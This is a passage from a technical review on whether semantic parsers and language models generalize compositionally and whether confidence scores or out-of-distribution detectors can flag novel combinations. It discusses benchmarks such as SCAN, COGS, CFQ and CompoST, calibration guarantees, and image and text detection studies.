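The system appeared to meet its 10% target, but the experts' judgements put the rate nearly twice as high. Switching to the test suite raised the measured rate by 2.7 to 10.2 points across all four models. The stricter test was not reliably closer to the experts' rate, since its rate was too low for one model and too high for the other. One reason is that some reference queries are wrong. For example, a reference query for the phone number of Timmothy Ward searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so the test rejects a model's query that returns the number. The researchers estimate that about 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query.

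Execution labels can also overstate how well the confidence score works, because the same database is used to form the groups and to judge the answers. When the groups were formed on the test suite instead of the single database, XiYan-32B's AUROC rose by 8.3 points measured against the suite's labels, but by only 1.5 points measured against the experts' judgments. For Kwai-32B, the gains were 9.2 and 7.0 points.

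Even with perfect labels, the guarantee requires calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Only chance then determines which set a question is in. A compositional shift breaks this condition when calibration questions need familiar structures and later questions need new ones.

Suppose a threshold chosen on familiar questions lets through wrong answers for 10% of those questions and 40% of questions with new combinations. If a fifth of users' questions contain new combinations, the overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. Calibrating on questions with the same mixture would make the threshold stricter and bring the overall rate back to 10%. But the rate could still be 5% on familiar questions and 30% on new combinations, so the 10% guarantee would not hold for users who ask unusual questions.

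The confidence score may also be too coarse for a threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones. In a pilot on 500 questions from the ordinary version of Spider, XiYan-32B's 20 sampled queries per question all gave the same result for 465 of them. All 465 had the highest possible confidence, so no threshold could reject the wrong answers among them without rejecting the right ones too.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested the threshold on unseen databases by choosing it on 9 databases and applying it to 10 others, using 200 random splits. Judged by the single-database labels, the average rate of wrong answers stayed between 8.9% and 11.0%. This is reassuring but not surprising, because over many random splits, difficult databases tend to be on the calibration side about as often as on the test side.

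A shift from familiar to new structures always goes in the same direction, so it would not balance out in this way. They did not divide the questions by query structure. A suitable test would calibrate on structures from the parser's training data and then apply the threshold to structures absent from it. An operator who expects new combinations would need calibration questions whose structures are also new to the parser. If the parser is a language model with undisclosed training data, nobody outside the developer can be sure which structures are new to it.

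## Language models whose training data is unknown

A large language model can act as a semantic parser without task-specific training if its prompt includes instructions and a few sentences paired with their programs. No one can check whether a combination is new to such a parser when its training data is unknown, because a combination missing from the prompt may have occurred many times in the pretraining data. Prompted models have done well on SCAN, COGS and CFQ since 2022, but no one appears to have published a test of whether a current model's uncertainty can be used to detect new combinations.

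### Three meanings of novelty

| New relative to | What has to be searched | Who can search it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A few worked examples | Anyone who can read the prompt |
| The fine-tuning data | The pairs used to adapt the model to the task | Whoever fine-tuned the model |
| The pretraining data | Most of the text the model learned from | Usually only the developer |

"Who produced Inception?" may be new in the first two senses but very familiar in the third, because many web pages answer it. The 2021 parsers had no pretraining, so only the task's own training set mattered for them. Kim and Linzen could therefore define a novel combination in COGS as one that never occurs in training.

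It can be hard to tell whether a combination is new to a model even when the pretraining data is public. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) note in *CompoST* that the data for open models such as OLMo are so large that it is hard to check for anything beyond exact string matches. Such a search would miss a reworded question.

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that learn an artificial grammar from 14 examples. They knew all the training data, so they could check how new each test grammar was. A transformer got 95.2% of the new queries right on the standard test, but 178 of the 200 test grammars used a set of rule forms that had already occurred together in training. Another 21 recombined familiar forms, and only one contained a new form. When they tested a rule form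 that was absent from training, the transformer got every query wrong.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining exposure inflates scores. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) describes replacing the words in compositional benchmarks with words absent from pretraining. The accuracy of pretrained models fell drastically, while that of models without pretraining did not. Part of the drop may be due to the difficulty of handling unknown words.

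Other evidence suggests that exposure isn't the whole explanation. Orhan found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on program code, improved accuracy on SCAN and COGS, which are both in English. That pretraining data is unlikely to have contained many of the test combinations.

### Prompted parsers in 2022

Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, defined novelty relative to the prompt. They used MCD splits of CFQ and SCAN and a template split of GeoQuery, and gave each model up to ten examples. In the familiar condition, the examples came from the same side of the split as the question. In the novel condition, they came from the other side. The measure was the share of accuracy lost:

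Relative gap = (familiar accuracy − novel accuracy) / familiar accuracy

On GeoQuery, larger models had smaller gaps between their accuracy on familiar and novel combinations in all four model families. On SCAN and CFQ, only OpenAI's Codex got more than 1% right. The larger Codex model parsed about 16% of novel SCAN commands correctly and the smaller one about 2%, yet their relative gaps were similar. The relative gap therefore means little when a parser gets nearly everything wrong. Even in the familiar condition, the prompt may lack the needed combination, because ten examples can't show every structure on one side of a split.

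In the same year, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues largely solved CFQ in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*. They built on a method that breaks a SCAN command such as "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model translates these in order, and its input at each step includes its earlier answers.

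CFQ questions are harder to divide, so Codex first analyses the question's grammar through a series of prompts. The system then selects 4 to 35 examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions, choosing ones that match parts of this analysis. Finally, Codex translates a sequence of increasingly complex questions that ends with the original one. Accuracy averaged 95.0% over the three MCD splits, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system. A similar procedure reached 99.2% on COGS.

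Drozdov and colleagues considered whether Codex had memorized the test data. On 500 questions from the first MCD split, Codex scored 80.8% with ordinary examples and 94.4% with decomposition. They argue that memorization would have helped both methods, so the gain must come from the prompt. This argument doesn't rule out that memorization contributed to the 80.8%. It is more reassuring that they had replaced Freebase's identifiers with readable names, so Codex could not have copied the published answers word for word.

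### CompoST

CompoST tests whether a model that can answer simple questions can also answer their combinations. One of its examples starts with two questions:

- Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?
- Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?

A model that can translate both should also be able to translate a question that combines them, such as "Which parent of Malia Obama is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child?"

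Schmidt and colleagues took connected groups of facts from DBpedia, a public knowledge base, and generated a question and a SPARQL query for each group and each connected part of it. Their three datasets have 2,803 question-query pairs each. The training questions contain up to 75% of the links in a full group in the easy dataset, up to 50% in the medium one and up to 25% in the hard one. The score is F1, which compares the answers the model's query returns with the correct answers and is 1 for a perfect match. The table shows the best model in each setting.

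| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Examples that supply every needed part | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned, with every needed part in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The first row is weak evidence about composition because, on the hard dataset, the best prompted model often failed on the parts themselves. It scored only 0.51 on questions with a single link. The fine-tuned model scored 0.92 to 0.95 on its training questions, so it had learned the parts, but it still did badly on the test questions.

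Some of that drop is due to query size, because the researchers sorted the remaining questions by number of links and put the half with more links in the test set. On the half with fewer links, the fine-tuned model scored 0.58, 0.57 and 0.34. The low test scores therefore reflect both new arrangements and longer queries, as do scores on SCAN's length split.

A second score gives full credit for a correct answer only if the model also gets every smaller question within the original question right. The best test result was 0.31 without the parts in the prompt and 0.57 with them.

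All the models date from 2024, and the best were Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini. The results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The newest published scores on the classic splits come from small models. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both released in 2024. They first trained each model to reproduce the correct programs token by token, then had it write eight programs per training question and rewarded the better ones. The table shows percent accuracy with the better of two reward schemes.

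| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with rewards | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 77.9 |
| CFQ, three MCD splits | 81.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |

These scores show how well small models generalize from a fine-tuning set. They are not the best that language models can do, since models given decomposition prompts in 2022 had already done much better on SCAN, COGS and CFQ.

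Purpose-built systems also do very well. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% on SCAN for a system trained on randomly generated grammars. The system in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) got 100% on all 18 COGS categories that put words into known structures, but 0% on one of the three structural categories. In that category, a phrase such as "on the table" modifies the subject, whereas in training such phrases modify only objects.

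*Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (Mohr, Dujany and Freitas, 2026) reports the most recent results for SPARQL. Its system first finds the classes and relations that a question might refer to, then builds the query. The system's F1 averaged 71.3% over five pairings of benchmark and knowledge base, ranging from 61.9% to 85.7%. Those benchmarks do not hold out combinations, so the scores aren't comparable with CompoST's.

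No one appears to have published scores for the strongest 2026 models on the compositional splits of SCAN, COGS or CFQ. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) tested GPT-5 as a prompted parser, but with five randomly drawn examples. The 2022 results make it unwise to assume that current models fail on these splits.

### Asking for the rules

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, propose estimating compositionality without a training-test split, because a model may have already seen the supposedly new combinations in pretraining, a problem they call combination leakage. They show the model every example in a small dataset and ask for a Python program that generates the outputs.

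Each input is a string of four letters, with two possible letters in each position, and each output is a grid of 16 cells. Each letter determines four cells. There are 16 possible inputs. The most compact correct description has one entry for each of the eight letters, linking it to its four cells. Counting one unit per letter or cell, its size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that simply lists all 16 examples has size 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every wrong output adds 20 to the size L, and the score is:

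Score = 100 · (320 − L) / 280, limited to between 0 and 100

A compact program with one wrong output has L = 60 and scores 92.9. A list of all the examples makes no errors but scores 0. The table shows average scores when each letter determines a row, a square block, a column or four scattered cells.

| Model | Row | Block | Column | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
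| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The examples determine the rule equally well in every column, because they include pairs of inputs that differ in a single letter. Xu and colleagues suggest that rows are easiest because their cells stay together when the model reads the grid as text. Programming skill doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because when Xu and colleagues described the scattered rules in words, all four models they checked turned them into programs with at least 98% accuracy.

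The method doesn't need unseen combinations, but pretraining may still affect the results, since models may do well on rows because they have seen many tables laid out that way. The rule score also doesn't measure how well a model parses new inputs. Given half of the examples, Qwen-Max predicted the remaining grids perfectly in the row condition, but its rule score there was only 46.7. Across models, the two measures were not significantly correlated. The rule score rates a model on a whole dataset, so it can't flag an individual question.

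### Uncertainty on new combinations

None of these studies of prompting, fine-tuning or rules measured uncertainty. The nearest direct evidence is the test of GPT-4 and Llama 3 on unseen SQL templates, which measured error detection rather than novelty detection. Evidence about one kind of confidence can't substitute for evidence about another, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

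According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), most deployed models do not expose the probabilities needed to compute token entropy and NLL. Open models such as Llama and Qwen provide them, so Fu and Liu's parsers would be suitable for repeating the 2021 experiment. There appear to be no results for stated confidence on novel combinations.

There is only indirect evidence on whether agreement between repeated samples predicts errors. Drozdov and colleagues used a vote over 16 outputs to choose an answer in their comparison methods, but did not report whether close votes predicted errors. Fu and Liu measured how often at least one of ten sampled programs was right. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

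| Test and training | One sample right | At least one of ten right | Share of failures that ten samples repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, third MCD split, fine-tuned | 77.9% | 83.3% | 24% |
| CFQ, third MCD split, with rewards | 83.4% | 83.6% | 1% |
| SCAN, length, fine-tuned | 11.0% | 23.8% | 14% |
| SCAN, length, with rewards | 23.9% | 24.4% | 1% |

When a model trained with rewards got its first program wrong, further samples almost never contained the right one. Agreement between samples can reveal these errors only if the wrong programs differ, and Fu and Liu did not report whether they do. They describe the output distribution as sharper after this training, so the samples may well repeat the same wrong program.

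Decomposition could also make detection harder. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained systems to split a new task into model calls that each look familiar. After training on short tasks, one such system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer. They did not test semantic parsing or measure uncertainty. If a parser worked this way, the model might be rightly confident in every call even when the system combined the results incorrectly, and the probabilities from those calls might not reflect the mistake.

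Even when the pretraining data are secret, researchers could run a direct test by giving a model the same question with two prompts, one whose examples include the needed combination and one whose examples include only its parts. Pretraining exposure would be the same, so any difference in uncertainty would have to come from the prompt. Hosseini and colleagues' design is close to this, and repeating it with an open model would mainly require recording the token probabilities.

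## The argument that uncertainty does not measure novelty

A parser's uncertainty can reveal a new combination only if unfamiliar inputs make the parser less sure of its output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training does not ensure this. Their experiments used classifiers, mostly of images. The argument applies only partly to semantic parsing, because a parser can often produce the right program for a new combination, whereas a classifier has no right answer for an image from an unseen class.

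### Unsure outputs and unusual features

Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs receives a picture of an airplane. It has to divide its probability between "cat" and "dog". If something in the picture resembles a feature that separates dogs from cats, the network may give "dog" a probability of 0.99. That number measures how strongly the evidence favours "dog" over "cat", not whether the picture shows either animal. Conversely, a picture of both a cat and a dog may get 0.5 for each, even if the training data contain many such pictures.

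Other detectors ignore the output and examine the network's internal vectors, or features. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which fits a normal distribution to the training vectors and measures how far a new vector z lies from it:

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training vectors and Σ their covariance, so a difference counts for more in directions where the training vectors vary little. For classifiers, the detector usually fits one mean per class and uses the nearest. But training doesn't encourage a network to learn features that don't help it tell the training classes apart, so an unseen class may get much the same vectors as a familiar one. The network computes its output probabilities from these vectors, so confidence can't separate the two classes either.

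Li and colleagues accept that both kinds of score sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. But they claim that this success depends on new inputs happening to produce uncertain outputs or unusual features, which training does not guarantee.

### Experiments with images

The simplest experiment used a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images from these classes correctly. When it was tested on dogs, their vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A smaller network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

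Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To find out how much information the features contained, they trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors of both familiar and new images. A real detector could not do this, because it has no new images to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate them on the harder test sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, but that is strictly true only for a linear classifier. If the new vectors formed a ring around the familiar ones, for example, distance from the centre would separate them even though no straight boundary could. Still, the best ordinary detector consistently did worse than the linear classifier.

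Much of that gap came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions that best revealed one set of new images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, so an operator would have to know what kind of novelty to expect.

Confidence also did poorly at detecting new images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, 14 networks accepted on average 66.5% of the new images in three test sets. This was partly because some familiar images fit several labels. With only these images as the familiar group, the AUROC was about 60% on one of the harder sets.

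### Ensembles, larger models and density models

The networks in an ensemble disagree when the training data allow different solutions. Li and colleagues argue that unlimited familiar data would allow only one solution, so the disagreement would disappear even though new inputs would still exist. They illustrate this with a linear layer that sorted fixed image features into three classes. As the training set grew, uncertainty about the layer's weights shrank and detection of new inputs got worse.

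This argument is less convincing for a parser. Enough familiar data can determine the weights of a linear layer, but even unlimited SCAN commands without "jump twice" would not show how to translate that phrase. Flexible networks could produce the same output for every familiar command but different outputs for "jump twice". Ensembles improved detection on SCAN and CFQ, but that experiment did not test whether the advantage shrinks with more training data.

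Larger models do detect new images better. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the 1,000 classes, the share of new images that passed the confidence threshold fell from 83.2% for a small network to 56.2% for the largest version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on internet-scale data. The linear classifier still had an error of more than 5% on DINOv2's features. Some other models improved sharply because their pretraining data included the collection the test images came from, so the images were new only relative to the fine-tuning data. On a newer benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), every supervised model tested accepted most of the new images at the same 95% threshold, which also suggests that scale has not solved the problem.

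Another remedy is to train the network to assign high uncertainty to a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection of most unseen classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. Similarly, training a parser to assign high uncertainty to unusual arrangements might make it worse at parsing them.

Density models seem closer to the right question because they estimate p(x), the probability of an input under the training distribution. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that x is new depends on a ratio:

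p(x | new) / p(x | familiar)

The density of familiar data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and new values are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. An accurate density model flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, in effect flags the higher values and reaches 92.1%. So a better density model is not always a better detector. The wrong model is still a poor choice if nobody knows where the new values will lie. If their mean were −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the accurate model's would stay at 85.5%.

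A density model can also be too detailed. If half the training pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, a model that tracks breeds will rate a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat. Similarly, any particular long question is improbable, even when it has a familiar structure.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, by Zhang and Wischik, defends the ratio as a principled method. The ratio requires a stand-in for the distribution of new inputs. For compositional shift, one candidate is a model that knows how common each word is but not how words combine. "Jump twice" would get a high ratio because both words are common but the pair never occurs in training. No one appears to have tested such a ratio on SCAN or CFQ.

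### Feature distance in text

Feature distances have worked well for text when the topic or style changes. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged a model's vectors over all the tokens in a text and measured the Mahalanobis distance to the training texts. They also tried a relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a broad background collection and so approximates the ratio above. The table compares both distances with perplexity, which ranks outputs in the same order as average NLL. The figures are AUROCs in percent, using the model's output.

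| New text | Task | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | Summarization | 42.4 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Reddit stories | Summarization | 90.9 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Subtitles | Translation | 35.9 | 93.5 | 95.9 |
| Medical texts | Translation | 36.3 | 78.4 | 84.5 |
| Law texts | Translation | 39.2 | 48.2 | 35.5 |

No score detected the law texts. Of all the test sets, they shared the most individual words with the training data, and Ren and colleagues suggest that this overlap contributed to the failure. A compositional shift keeps the vocabulary the same by design, so the failure on law texts is more relevant to parsing than the successes on Reddit stories.

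Averaging over tokens can also hide novelty. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while new texts have vectors near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so distance from the mean cannot distinguish them. The paper's method learns which tokens to weight more heavily. For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it raised the AUROC of input-based detection from 69.0% to 97.5%. In translation, it still accepted about 70% of new inputs at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

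In that example the individual vectors are new, not just their pairing, whereas a new combination of familiar words may not produce any unusual vector. But an encoder's vector for a word depends on the words around it, so "jump" may have an unusual vector in "jump twice". No one appears to have published a test of this with a semantic parser.

A linear classifier like the one in the image experiments could show whether the features contain the information needed to separate new inputs from familiar ones. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) used classifiers this way on networks that predict the properties of materials. None of 15 ordinary detectors had an average AUROC above 53.1%. In some settings a trained classifier separated familiar and new materials almost perfectly, so the detectors were missing information that the features contained. In other settings the classifier also failed,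 so a better detector using the same features would be unlikely to help. When the networks made larger errors on new materials than on familiar ones, distance and density scores tended to detect the new materials better as the gap in error grew.

The labels that mark test examples as new also need checking. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 32.6% to a test whose supposedly new class was in the training data. Removing that class from training raised the AUROC to 91.1%. On correctly built tests, trained classifiers still found information that ordinary detectors missed.

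### Changes of topic and changes of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) helps explain why no single score works everywhere. It distinguishes background shift, a change in features such as topic or style that do not affect the correct label, from semantic shift, a change in the features that determine the label. The study compared a classifier's confidence with the perplexity that a separate language model, GPT-2, gave the input. These are four of its AUROCs, in percent:

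| Familiar text | New text | Shift | Confidence | Input perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other categories | Semantic | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| Film reviews | Reviews edited to reverse their verdict | Semantic | 63.7 | 53.5 |
| Sentence pairs from several genres | Pairs that differ by an antonym | Semantic | 55.3 | 4.5 |

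Confidence was better than perplexity at detecting new categories but worse at detecting a new topic. It was close to chance on the business reviews. Lower confidence on those reviews would not have been justified, because the classifier got 94.4% of them right, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews.

The one language test by Li and colleagues may partly reflect the same effect. They gave sentence pairs based on image captions to a publicly available model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted about 95% of the caption pairs, so confidence did not help detect them. But in the 2021 study, a similar model's accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 80.4% on the same change of data, so much of the confidence was probably justified.

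Compositional shift fits neither category well, because it changes only how familiar parts are arranged. The edited reviews are perhaps the closest case, since annotators changed as little as possible, and both scores did poorly on them. Repetition can also distort density scores. In the antonym pairs, the second sentence largely repeats the first. GPT-2 gives repeated text a high probability, so it scored the new pairs as more ordinary than the familiar ones.

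### Confidence in a new program

Each step of a decoder is a classification over possible tokens, so the basic argument applies to parsers. Training rewards predicting the right next token and doesn't reward signalling that a question is unfamiliar. But a parser's confidence in a new program may be justified. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, found that recurrent parsers could translate "jump around right" after many examples of other verbs with "around right". The parsers failed when they had to work out "around right" from separate experience of "around" and "right". Both cases involve new combinations, but high confidence would be justified only in the first.

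In the Texas example from earlier, one question can produce either kind of confidence, or none. In training, `largest` occurs only with `city`, and "river" always leads to `river`. For "What is the largest river in Texas?", these two patterns conflict at the step after `largest(`. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the decoder relies on | `river` | `city` | Token entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
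| The word in the question | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.056 | Right program, no warning |
| What usually follows `largest(` | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.056 | Wrong program, no warning |
| Both equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | Either program, with a warning |

Entropy cannot distinguish the first two cases. It detects the new combination only in the third, when the parser has not settled on a rule and spreads its probability over several continuations.

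The reasoning so far is theoretical. Measurements on SCAN and CFQ show that entropy usually rose on new combinations, so something like the third case was common for those small parsers. Li and colleagues did not test a model that writes sequences, and their results do not contradict these measurements. Their argument suggests that the signal may weaken as parsers improve, because a parser that has learned the right rule belongs in the first row, but this prediction has not been tested.

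### Images with familiar parts in new places

A detector can also check the arrangement directly instead of relying on the model's uncertainty. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this for images. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as the rim, body, handle and base of a cup. CLIP, a model that links images with text, then helps locate those parts in the picture. One score measures how well each part matches its description.

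A second score, compositional consistency, checks where the parts are. The system matches small patches from each part to patches in reference images, which make up 1% of the training set. It then finds the shift, rotation, scaling or shear that best aligns them. If dᵢ is the distance that remains between the patches in pair i, and sᵢ is how similar they look, the score is:

Consistency = average over matched pairs of e^(−dᵢ²) · sᵢ

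A patch that looks exactly right contributes 1 if it is in the right place and 0.37 if it is one unit away. The detector adds a weighted version of this score to the score for the parts and marks the image as new if the total is low.

Liu and colleagues built two tests of arrangement. For the first, they used an image generator to draw objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside, along with normal versions for comparison. For the second, they grouped ImageNet classes with similar parts, such as unicycles, tricycles and mountain bikes, and treated one class at a time as familiar.

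| Detector | Impossible objects, AUROC | Similar classes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method on each test | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| Faster version, without locating parts or checking positions | 81.1% | 64.6% |
| Full method | 94.2% | 75.4% |

The full method did best on both tests, but it accepted 46.4% of the impossible objects at a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal ones. It also examines each part more closely than the faster version, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the consistency score. The researchers acknowledge that the similar classes differ in more than arrangement. The full method processes about 1.5 images a second, compared with 89 for a simple baseline.

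A parsing counterpart would have to identify the parts of a question and the relations between them without relying on the parser's program, which may have replaced an unfamiliar relation with a familiar one. The local structures of Bogin and colleagues are the nearest existing equivalent, but they come from the correct program. The check would also have to tolerate harmless variation. A small reference set is enough for cups because their parts are nearly always in the same places, but people constantly ask questions whose exact arrangement is new. Treating `river` and `city` as interchangeable could provide this tolerance for programs, as rotation and scaling do for images.

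The image test also has an advantage over parsing because the odd combination it looks for, such as a cup with its handle inside, is itself a mistake. A new combination in parsing can be a good question, such as "What is the largest river in Texas?", so the system would still need to check separately whether the parser got it right.
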